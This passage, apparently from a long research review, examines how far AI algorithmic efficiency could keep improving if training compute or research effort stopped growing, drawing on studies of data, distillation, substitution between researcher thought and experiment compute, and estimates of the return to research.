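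In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an account of the same project, Josephson (2025) estimates that compute-dependent methods have supplied perhaps 99 per cent of the total gain, but he still expects progress to continue on fixed hardware. One of his examples is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained in 2.8 million chip-hours while US export controls limited its access to the best chips. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B performed no better after 31 million hours on faster chips. Differences in training data may explain part of the gap. DeepSeek's most important methods, such as mixture-of-experts, were compute-dependent, but its runs were already large enough for them to help without further growth.

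### What history looks like at constant compute

Forethought used the original figures from Gundlach's team to compare growing and fixed training runs between 2017 and 2025. Efficiency increased 21,400-fold with growing runs, doubling about every 7 months. With runs held at 10¹⁸ operations, it increased only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

Most of that 155-fold gain still comes from the switch to Transformers, so a laboratory that already used them would have had much less to gain. If we count only the 2.6-fold saving from everything else and spread it over the years from 2017 to 2023, efficiency doubled about every four years. This estimate leaves out rebalancing and better data.

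The result would be different for a laboratory with a large fixed budget. If it had trained LSTMs with 10²² operations year after year and then discovered the Transformer, it would have gained a saving of several hundredfold at once, without enlarging its runs. Fixed compute stops the savings from old discoveries from growing, but new discoveries can still add savings, and a scale-dependent one saves more when the fixed budget is large. Gundlach's team found only two such changes in about a decade, so progress of this kind would probably come in rare jumps.

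Forethought draws two opposing conclusions about future progress with fixed compute. Past progress at constant compute was slower than people thought, which is a reason to expect less in future. But if each increase in the size of training runs makes new methods worthwhile, past progress is also a less reliable guide to future progress. Laboratories that stopped at runs of 10³² operations might still have many useful methods to find that would have been worthless at 10²⁷. Both arguments are reasonable, but only the first is based on measurements.

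Governments that cap training runs to limit AI would have more time if most gains depend on scale. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap runs at 10²⁴ operations. Its drafters also wanted to ban research on algorithms, because they assumed that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. With runs capped, the compute needed would probably fall more slowly, which weakens the case for the ban.

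### Better training data

Gundlach's team did not test training data. They measured how well models predict a fixed collection of text, which is a poor way to compare models that learned from different collections. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of the gains came from data. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 learned from large amounts of artificial mathematics, code and questions resembling those in benchmarks. Millidge compares this to a child whose parents have prepared it for one exam since birth. He admits that he has no detailed evidence, and suggests training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change matters more.

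Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. In runs of 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and six years of better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. All the recipes were for Transformers, so the comparison leaves out the switch from LSTMs.

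Upgrading data and recipe together saved less than the two separate gains multiplied together. Patel and Han put the joint gain at 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas 12 times 3.7 is 44. They also warn that the results depend on which recipes and collections represent each year. The Pile, a large collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the 2019 web text, probably because the benchmarks test little of what it contains. The collections might rank very differently on programming tests.

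Much of the improvement in data came from filtering, and filtering matters less in large runs. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and on five filtered versions of the same sample. Small models did better with filtering, but models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained on it for long enough. These larger models could learn even from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled, perhaps because "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

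This is less of a problem for a laboratory with fixed compute, because existing filters keep their value if training runs stop growing. Mohri and colleagues predict that a full archive of 240 trillion tokens would beat a standard filtered version only at about 10³⁰ operations, thousands of times more than the largest runs of 2026. The best filter becomes looser well before that. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that keeping the top 3 per cent of documents worked best in small runs, and its trend lines imply keeping the top 10 to 30 per cent at 10²³ operations.

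A bigger difficulty is that better filtering can add little once a laboratory has picked out the best text that its compute allows it to use. Most of the collections that Patel and Han compared are different selections from the same web archive. To improve further, a laboratory needs new data, such as worked solutions by experts or simulated websites in which models practise tasks. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already spend billions of dollars on data, and Millidge guesses that such spending has grown as fast as spending on compute. If so, part of the apparent improvement in the use of compute comes from a growing input of human work, and that part would slow if this input also stopped growing.

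### Distillation and artificial data

A distilled model, or "student", learns to match the probabilities that its "teacher" gives to each possible next piece of text. These are more informative than seeing only the piece that came next, so the student learns with less compute. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani et al., 2025) measured the benefit with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. If a teacher already existed, or if many students could share one, distillation beat ordinary training up to an amount of compute that was higher for larger students. Ordinary training always caught up with enough compute or data. A laboratory that had no teacher and needed only one model did better to use all its compute on ordinary training.

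Distillation therefore cannot keep raising the ability of the best model on a fixed budget. Some students in these experiments did end with a lower error than their teachers. But beyond a certain point, students learned less from stronger teachers, apparently because they could no longer imitate them well.

If the largest training runs stopped growing, distillation would still let smaller models close most of the gap with the leading models. It would also increase the effective thinking time of a laboratory's AI researchers, because the same chips can run more copies of a smaller model.

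Training on synthetic data can make a model better than the one that generated the data, if there is an outside check on quality. For example, a model can attempt a mathematics problem a hundred times and then train on the attempts that reached the known answer. The check adds information that the model did not have. But the attempts use compute, and when total compute is fixed, it has to be taken from other uses.

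### Which gains carry over

Patel and Han come closest to directly measuring progress with fixed training compute, because they compared methods from different years at the same budget. Their gain of 1.57 times a year doubles efficiency about every 18 months, compared with the 8 months that Ho and colleagues estimated from runs that were growing. Better recipes alone, at 1.24 times a year, would double it about every three years. This suggests roughly half the pace of improvement in pre-training would remain at first, most of it from better data. The true share could be well above or below half, because the experiments used runs millions of times smaller than the leading ones.

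Training recipes might improve faster if runs stopped growing. Patel and Han think the main value of recent work on model design was to make larger runs possible, since training can fail in new ways as models and data centres grow. Researchers who no longer had to prepare for larger runs could spend that time on saving compute.

Post-training is the largest unknown, because no public study has measured how its benefits change with compute. Forethought thinks they probably grow. A model can learn from rewards for correct answers only if it gets some right, and small models often don't. A leading laboratory's models are already large enough to get some right, and would remain so with fixed compute. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year although training compute had grown little. Efficiency gains that depend on larger runs can hardly explain this,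 so better data and post-training probably do. But companies were still increasing spending on data and experiments that year.

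## Whether better algorithms can be found without more experiments

An AI company that stopped buying chips could still put more thought into its research by hiring people or running more efficient AI researchers on the chips it has. How much faster its algorithms would improve depends on how well thought can replace experiments. Estimates range from not at all to without limit, and the only study of AI companies' own spending has produced estimates at both extremes.

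### Hardware as the driver of algorithms

Years before large language models, Robin Hanson noticed that algorithms and hardware had improved at similar rates in many fields. Over 15 years, computers became 43 million times faster at one production-planning task. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. In chess programs, hardware and algorithms each accounted for about half of the progress. Hanson found the similar rates odd, because a few huge companies design chips, while many small groups write algorithms and copy from one another.

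Hanson suggested that people always have plenty of decent ideas for algorithms but lack the computing power to try them, so better hardware leads to better algorithms. He later added that people may already know of algorithms that help only on bigger machines, as with Transformers, whose efficiency gains depend on scale. Either way, algorithmic progress would slow whenever hardware progress did, and he concluded that self-improving programs were less likely to make huge gains.

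Algorithms improved while computing power grew, but this is weak evidence that better algorithms require more experiments. Any two things that grow exponentially for decades will look connected, and the number of researchers was growing too. To find out what would happen if only thought increased, we have to separate its contribution from that of computing power.

### Thought and experiments in one formula

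Economists usually combine two inputs with a formula that keeps the elasticity of substitution constant. Let L be the amount of thought that goes into research, K the compute for experiments and Y the pace of progress, and set all three to 1 today. Then

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight of compute, and ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, with σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so with K still at 1 the pace can never exceed α^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83), this limit is 0.5^(−5) = 32, which means unlimited thought would make progress at most 32 times as fast.

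The table shows how many times faster progress becomes as thought increases and experiment compute stays the same, with equal weights.

| σ | ρ | 10 times the thought | 100 times | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
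| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

These are speeds before ideas get any harder to find, so a laboratory that reached its ceiling would slow down again from there.

Tom Davidson's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) treats this formula as the most precise version of the argument that a shortage of compute would hold up AI researchers. One well-known estimate for US manufacturing puts σ for labour and capital at 0.7, which implies a ceiling of about 6. Estimates from other parts of the economy imply ceilings from 2 to about 100.

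The value of σ hardly matters for a tenfold increase in thinking, which makes progress two to three times as fast in every row of the table. After a millionfold increase, the rows differ by a factor of 500.

The equal weights are a generous guess. If companies spend sensibly, α should match the share of the research budget that goes to compute. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill put that share at about two-thirds for OpenAI. Setting α to two-thirds, with a ρ of −0.2, lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6.

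### Reasons to doubt the ceiling

Davidson thinks these ceilings are too low for AI research. The estimates of σ come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, but the ceilings depend on extrapolating them to factors of thousands or millions. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of faster or cleverer ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. A sixfold speedup would already reach the ceiling implied by the manufacturing estimate, although the figure is only a guess.

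Estimates over longer periods also tend to give a σ closer to 1. Charles Jones has suggested that this is because a factory that suddenly gets many more workers cannot use them well at first, but its managers eventually find production methods that suit the new mix. Davidson expects fast AI researchers to reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks, where people would need years. He adds that an unlimited number of them could do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads. Although nobody will ever do this, the possibility means that the formula's ceiling cannot be literally true.

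He also objects that a laboratory needs experiments rather than compute as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the supposedly fixed input also grows.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those experiments. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments must have fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. The number has fallen for the world as a whole, but perhaps not for each company. A company that spends 100 times as much on its largest model can also spend 100 times as much on testing, and so run as many tests at a thousandth of full size as before.

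Davidson also finds a maximum speed-up of less than tenfold implausible, because abundant thought could improve which experiments are run, how they are designed, how large they are, and when they are stopped. The AI researchers Forethought interviewed were less sure. They expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck, and thought abundant AI labour might make progress between 2 and 20 times as fast.

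*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* reaches a similar conclusion to Davidson's by imagining the opposite case, a laboratory with today's compute but fewer researchers and much less time to think. Anyone who expects that laboratory to make much less progress should also expect one with far more thought to make much more. Otherwise, extra thought would have to stop helping at almost exactly the level companies have now, which would be a strange coincidence. There is some evidence for that coincidence, however, because today's researchers complain that they have too little compute, and they would not if they could barely keep their chips busy.

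The formula treats both inputs alike, so it also limits what more compute can achieve without more thought. Since 2012, compute for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude, and research labour by perhaps three or four. If σ were well below 1, researchers would now be so scarce relative to chips that more chips would be nearly worthless, and companies would not keep increasing their spending on them. This is a good argument against a low σ if the second input is compute, but it fails if the second input is the number of experiments near full size, because that number has hardly grown.

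Davidson guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, so that compute would start to matter only after thought had grown many thousandfold. He put the chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware at 10 to 40 per cent. Even then, laboratories might struggle to use so much thought at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that their methods of coordinating many AI researchers would have to improve as fast as the number of researchers grew.

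### What AI companies' spending implies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ from AI companies themselves. They collected yearly figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 observations in all. Their method relies on the fact that chips became far cheaper relative to researchers over this period. A company that can easily replace thought with computing should react to cheaper chips by using many more of them per researcher. If H is the number of researchers, w their wage and r the price of a unit of compute, a company that keeps its costs down will choose

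ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

so σ is the slope of a line through the data. Whitfill and Wu found a slope of 2.58, which means that thought and compute replace each other very easily.

They then replaced compute with the number of experiments that a company could run at the size of its largest models, because experiments may have to grow as models do. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thought adds nothing unless the number of experiments rises too.

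A simplified example shows why the answer reverses. Suppose that the price of computing falls to a tenth relative to wages, and that a company keeps the same researchers but uses 380 times as much compute for research. Since 380 is 10^2.58, σ is 2.58. Now suppose that the company's largest training runs have also grown 380-fold and that its experiments must grow in proportion. The company then runs as many experiments as before, but each one costs 38 times as much relative to a researcher's wage. If the company could replace experiments with thought, it would have run fewer of them as they became more expensive. It ran the same number, so σ is 0. Spending is the same in both cases, but the first calculation treats compute as the input and the second treats experiments as the input.

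The two results held up in other versions of the analysis. Whitfill and Wu obtained 2.30 and −0.01 using only data from DeepMind, which has the best wage data. They obtained 1.49 and −0.77 using only data from 2020 onwards, though from just 16 observations.

There is some reason to prefer the version with frontier-sized experiments, because taking the size of training runs into account completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. But that version also has worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company in every year. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio were constant. But a constant ratio also means that the number of frontier-sized experiments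 never changes, so the data contain almost no information about how companies adjust it. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

The result for raw compute is also weakened by its use of chip-hour prices, which understate how cheap computing has become because better algorithms let researchers do more with each hour. In an online comment, Whitfill redid the estimate assuming that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, and σ dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. In the formula with equal weights, a σ of 0.89 gives a ceiling of around 300. A σ one standard error lower gives about 14, and a σ one standard error higher gives a ceiling too large to matter. The correction doesn't change the result for the version with frontier-sized experiments, since better algorithms improve the test runs and the largest runs alike.

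Researchers could run more of those experiments even on fixed compute. Whitfill and Wu's model includes a factor for how far researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-sized one, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu assumed that this factor stayed constant, but more thought might improve it. It would also help if training runs stopped growing, because experiments would no longer have to keep getting bigger.

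### How much compute past discoveries needed

Many important methods came from small experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used, and added up the compute for all the experiments in the paper that introduced each one.

| Innovation | Purpose | Operations in the original experiments |
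|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | splitting text into pieces | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| AdamW | adjusting parameters during training | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer | the design of the network | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| RMSNorm | rescaling signals inside the network | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| FlashAttention | moving data efficiently on the chip | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |
| ZeRO | fitting very large models into many chips' memory | negligible |

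Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so their inventors did not have to train a model to see whether it got worse. They did need hardware, though. The ZeRO paper used chips with about as much computing power as 50 of Nvidia's H100s, which AI companies widely used in 2024. The Transformer paper trained all its models on a single machine with eight much weaker chips.

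Barnett then estimated that about half of the 36 would have been possible if nobody had been allowed more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and also about half under a limit of eight H100s. He concluded that limits on compute alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Researchers under such a limit would also use compute more sparingly, which his count does not take into account.

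For innovations that needed a substantial amount of compute, the amount required grew 2.5-fold a year. The compute used in leading training runs grew faster, so the experiments became smaller relative to the models they eventually improved. If the trend continues, a typical innovation of this kind will take 10²⁴ operations by 2028, and a budget that seemed ample in 2020 will be far too small. But part of this growth may have occurred because researchers with more chips tend to run bigger experiments, even when smaller ones would be enough.

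The catalogue covers only successes. If a team tried nine ideas that failed before the one it published, and each used about as much compute, the discovery took ten times the listed amount. The catalogue also leaves out post-training, everything the leading companies keep secret, and later work by other teams to check that a method still helps in large models. A company with fixed compute would have to fit all of this within its limit. The finding that half of the innovations fit under a severe limit is therefore good evidence that people can devise valuable methods with little compute, but poor evidence that they can also identify the valuable ones that way.

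### When small experiments mislead

Tests on small models can overstate how much a new algorithm will speed up the training of larger ones. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer, or rule for adjusting parameters, and inventors of rivals had claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten optimizers on models of four sizes, tuning each one carefully. The best rivals were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. A laboratory that had tested only the smallest size would have expected a 40% gain in speed on the largest, rather than 10%, and leading models are much larger still.

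The comparison also casts doubt on saving compute by stopping unpromising runs early. The ranking of two optimizers sometimes reversed before the end of training, because the adjustments shrink as training goes on. Stopping halfway could have meant dropping the better optimizer.

Small experiments can also make a useful method look bad. Two of the attention methods that Sanderson and colleagues tested made their smaller model worse, although developers use them successfully in large ones. Josephson, who described the same project, draws the pessimistic conclusion that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. The Transformer does not fit this view well. It brought the largest scale-dependent saving anyone has measured, and by Barnett's count its inventors needed less compute than the inventors of RMSNorm, a minor refinement. Its advantage was already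 large in experiments that a single machine could run. Researchers with a small experiment budget could not detect benefits that appear only in very large runs, and nobody knows how many methods have such benefits.

Small experiments are more useful when they are run as a series across model sizes. The optimizer results at four sizes show a trend, and a laboratory that had plotted it would not have expected a gain of 1.4 times in a large model. Planning such a series and judging how far to trust the trend takes thought, so this is one place where thought replaces compute. The approach fails if a method behaves differently in models larger than anyone has tested.

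### Correcting the return to research for compute

Estimates of the return to research come from years in which thinking and the compute used for experiments grew together. If only thinking grows, the return is lower. Ho and Whitfill calculate how much lower, assuming σ is 1.

They start with OpenAI in the years after November 2022. Its compute grew about 3.7-fold a year (1.3 in natural logarithms), its staff 2.3-fold (0.85), and the efficiency of algorithms threefold (1.1). To combine compute and staff, they weight each by its share of spending. OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024, which makes compute's share 59 per cent. A fuller accounting, which includes staff equity and leaves out employees who do no research, raises it to about 75 per cent. They use 67 per cent, midway between the two estimates.

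growth of research effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

When thought and compute both grow, each doubling of effort nearly doubles efficiency. But if cumulative thought doubles while compute stays fixed, effort rises by a factor of only 2^0.33, or about 1.26. The return to thought alone is a third of r, or 0.32, so efficiency improves by about 25 per cent.

The essay also contains estimates that use the number of published papers to measure research effort. Tadepalli lists them as 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. Dividing by three lowers them to 0.63 and 0.42, and lowers the top of the range for language models from 3.21 to 1.07. This correction changes the outlook considerably, because it matters whether the return is above 1 once better algorithms themselves supply the researchers.

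Dividing by three goes too far if better algorithms also let experiments run on less compute, as Davidson argues, because effective experiment compute then grows even on fixed chips. It doesn't go far enough if σ is below 1, because thought then matters less as it becomes more abundant. With σ at 0.83, a hundredfold increase in thought would lower its weight from a third to about a sixth. The shares also reflect what each input contributes only if OpenAI had found the best balance between staff and chips, and a company that more than doubles in size each year may have been unable to hire as fast as it wanted.

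### Forecasts with slower compute growth

The main model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill and colleagues, has experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, so thought makes no difference. This assumption rules out a self-sustaining acceleration through software alone, so the forecast is not evidence against one.

In this model, after a short adjustment, algorithmic efficiency grows at r times the rate of experiment compute. Training compute and experiment compute grow together, and an AI model's time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The growth rate of the time horizon is therefore proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon.

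Whitfill and colleagues forecast AI progress using OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, models would complete month-long software tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the past trend suggests. They would reach 80 per cent reliability seven years later than the trend suggests. Delays are longer for harder milestones because less of the progress towards them happens before the slowdown.

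The rule of proportion is less suitable when compute stops growing completely, because it implies that progress would stop the same day. Under the equation behind the rule, a constant supply of experiments is a constant research effort, so algorithms would keep improving at a falling rate, as in the formula for constant effort. The forecast leaves out this adjustment because it takes only months while compute is growing fast, but if compute stopped growing, the adjustment would be the only progress left.

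An appendix adds researchers to the model as a second input. The result stays the same if growth in their number slows along with growth in compute, but it would change if AI researchers multiplied while compute stayed fixed.

### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill think little more can be learned from statistics on past spending, and they propose experiments. A laboratory could give groups of researchers random compute budgets and count the useful methods each group finds. It could also test methods that work in small training runs in steadily larger ones. These larger runs become very expensive near the frontier, where only a few companies can afford them.

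Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, still describe the evidence on substitution as inconclusive. They suggest randomising both staff and compute across teams or, more cheaply, using AI researchers in place of people. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

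The survey would detect a σ near zero, because managers would then say that doubling the number of researchers would barely help, but it could not settle the dispute over ceilings. With equal weights, doubling the thought makes progress 1.41 times as fast if σ is 1 and 1.40 times as fast if σ is 0.83, and no manager can tell these apart. Yet progress has no ceiling if σ is 1, while at 0.83 it can never exceed 32 times its original rate. Only a test with hundreds or thousands of times the usual thought per experiment would show a clear difference, and no company could hire enough people for that.

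AI systems that do research make such a test conceivable. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. The balance between thought and experiments is therefore shifting much faster than it did in Whitfill and Wu's data. But no company publishes how it divides its research spending between staff, experiments and AI systems, so outsiders cannot repeat the estimate.

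## How far efficiency gains would slow if research effort stopped growing

If algorithmic efficiency has been tripling every year and research effort then stops growing, typical estimates imply that algorithms would be about 8 times as efficient after five more years, instead of the 243 times that continued tripling would bring. The calculation uses r, the return to research. Published central estimates of r for software range from about 0.8 to 4, most with wide margins of error.

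### Estimating the return from two growth rates

Nobody has frozen research effort in a field of software to see what happens, so researchers estimate r from periods in which effort and efficiency both grew. The first line here is Jones's equation divided by A. If efficiency grows at a constant rate, the two changing factors on the right must cancel out, which gives the second line:

growth rate of A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

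0 = λ × growth rate of R − β × growth rate of A

So r = λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both rates are in log points, which measure changes in the natural logarithm. Tripling every year is a rate of 1.10 log points, and a rate of 0.86 log points multiplies effort by about 2.4 each year.

Estimates of efficiency growth disagree widely, and research effort is even harder to measure because no one records how much useful thought and experimentation goes into a field. Every estimate of r therefore uses a stand-in for effort, and the choice of stand-in strongly affects the result.

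### Chess programs

The most detailed data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program that *Estimating Idea Production* follows from 2013 to 2024. Its developers know that doubling the speed of the hardware adds about 99 points to the program's Elo rating, the usual measure of chess strength. A new version that is 99 points stronger on the same computer therefore counts as twice as efficient. The paper measures research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out changes to the program.

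Stockfish's tests grew by 23 per cent a year and its efficiency by 55 per cent. Dividing efficiency growth by test growth gives an r of 2.4, but this method works only once growth has settled at a steady rate. Fitting Jones's equation to all 255 data points gives an r of only 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At that value, tests growing by 23 per cent a year could sustain efficiency gains of only about 19 per cent a year. The fitted equation therefore implies that much of Stockfish's efficiency growth was temporary and came from using up its easier improvements.

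Chess is also unusual because testing and efficiency did not rise in step, so the data can separate λ from β. The fitted λ is 0.39, so doubling the number of tests a day speeds up progress by about 31 per cent. The fitted β is 0.48, so if the number of tests a day had stopped growing, each doubling of efficiency would have taken about 39 per cent longer than the last. The slowdown would be much steeper for the US economy, where β is about 3.1 in the published version of Bloom and colleagues' paper, slightly below the working paper's 3.4. At 3.1, each doubling would take about 8.6 times as long as the last.

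According to a statistical test, it is very unlikely that the amount of testing made no difference (p = 0.004). But developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case progress would partly explain the testing. Efficiency also grew unevenly, with a jump in 2020 when the developers added a small neural network that evaluates positions. Fishtest counts experiments rather than hours of thought, so the estimate measures the effect of more testing. A field in which thinking is the scarce input could behave differently.

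### Counting authors

For four other fields, *Estimating Idea Production* measures effort by the number of people who published papers on the subject, according to the OpenAlex database. It takes efficiency growth from earlier studies:

- In computer vision, efficiency doubled every 9 months between 2012 and 2022.
- In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, the amount of practice needed halved every 11 months between 2015 and 2019.
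- Programs that solve SAT problems, which ask whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, doubled in efficiency every 2 years between 1997 and 2018.
- Linear programming, a method for finding the best plan within fixed limits, became 9 times as efficient between 1998 and 2018, doubling about every 6.3 years.

The central estimates of r are 1.4 for vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 3.5 for SAT solvers and 1.1 for linear programming. Each one rests on a single average growth rate, which is too little data to fit the equation. The researchers therefore started with a very broad prior, centred on an r of 1 with a 90 per cent range from 0.03 to 37.5, and updated it with the one observation. The prior still has some influence on the results. For linear programming, dividing the growth rates gives 1.5, but the final estimate of 1.1 is much closer to the prior's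 centre.

The SAT figure is weaker still, because no one measured the two-year doubling time directly. The estimate combines a statement in one study, that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, with the usual two-year doubling of Moore's law.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, extend the comparison to algorithms in general. They cite a survey in which the median family of algorithms became 28 per cent more efficient each year on large problems. They estimate research effort from US programming employment, which rose about 12-fold between 1970 and 2014, and computer science degrees, which rose 20- to 25-fold. These increases average around 7 per cent a year, so r is about 4.

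They advise being especially cautious about that figure, and the survey results are another reason for caution. Close to half of the families barely improved, so the median is near the edge of that group. If a few more families had stagnated, the median, and therefore r, could have been close to zero.

Eth and Davidson raise these estimates by perhaps up to a factor of two for improvements, such as better fine-tuning, that multiply the gains from better training, and by perhaps another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. Both adjustments are judgements. The result is an overall range of 1 to 4 for AI software, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed computer hardware.

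### Estimates for language models

Ho and Whitfill's estimates of 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models are based on counts of papers instead of authors. Tadepalli also lists Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's estimate for vision, which is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

Counting papers within one field misses ideas that come from other fields. For example, computer vision researchers developed the residual connections that transformers use to let signals skip layers of the network. Ho and Whitfill suspect that, because academic research has expanded less than AI companies have, a broader count would show effort growing more slowly, which would raise r.

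Tadepalli instead uses the number of people working at leading AI companies. He puts its growth at 0.86 log points a year, based on 0.85 for OpenAI's staff and 0.88 for total headcount at AI laboratories in Epoch AI's data. Dividing his pooled estimate of efficiency growth, 0.92 log points a year, by this rate gives an r of 1.07.

Cunningham and colleagues weight each input by its share of research spending. They assume that staff and experiment compute have both roughly tripled each year, so total effort has too, whatever their weights. Algorithmic efficiency has also tripled each year, which makes r about 1.

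| Field | Source | Stand-in for research effort | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | *Estimating Idea Production* | Tests per day | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | *Estimating Idea Production* | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | *Estimating Idea Production* | Authors | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | *Estimating Idea Production* | Authors | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
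| Linear programming | *Estimating Idea Production* | Authors | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Running language models | Tadepalli | Company staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Training AI models | Cunningham and colleagues | Staff and compute, by spending | 1 | none given |
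| Algorithms in general | Eth and Davidson | Programmers and graduates | 4 | none given |

The ranges for chess and for running language models are 95 per cent intervals, and the others are 90 per cent intervals. None accounts for the possibility that the proxy for research effort is wrong.

### Five years of frozen effort

The worked example assumes that efficiency triples every year, close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues for language models, and that research effort has been growing at Tadepalli's rate for company staff. Dividing the efficiency growth rate of 1.10 (the natural log of 3) by the staff growth rate of 0.86 gives an r of about 1.28. All research effort, both people and experiments, then stops growing. The example also assumes that AI systems add nothing to research effort, however much they improve.

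If λ is 1, only the total amount of past effort matters. Because effort has grown so fast, everything that researchers have ever done adds up to just 1/0.86 years of work at the present level, or about 14 months. Five more years at that level multiply the total by 5.3, which is 2.4 doublings. Each of these brings 1.28 doublings of efficiency:

A(5) / A(0) = (1 + 0.86 × 5)^1.28 ≈ 8.4

In the first year of the freeze, efficiency rises 2.2-fold instead of threefold. By the end of the fifth year, it is growing only about 1.2-fold a year. After ten years it has risen 18-fold, compared with 59,000-fold if it had kept tripling every year.

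The slowdown is milder if researchers duplicate one another's work. With λ at 0.5, r stays the same, but β falls from 0.78 to 0.39. The table also shows the result if efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, which was Anson Ho's best guess in February 2026.

| Yearly gain before the freeze | r | λ | Gain after five frozen years | Gain at the old pace | Yearly factor after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
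| 3-fold | 1.28 | 1 | 8.4-fold | 243-fold | 1.2 |
| 3-fold | 1.28 | 0.5 | 19-fold | 243-fold | 1.4 |
| 10-fold | 2.68 | 1 | 87-fold | 100,000-fold | 1.5 |
| 10-fold | 2.68 | 0.5 | 466-fold | 100,000-fold | 2.1 |

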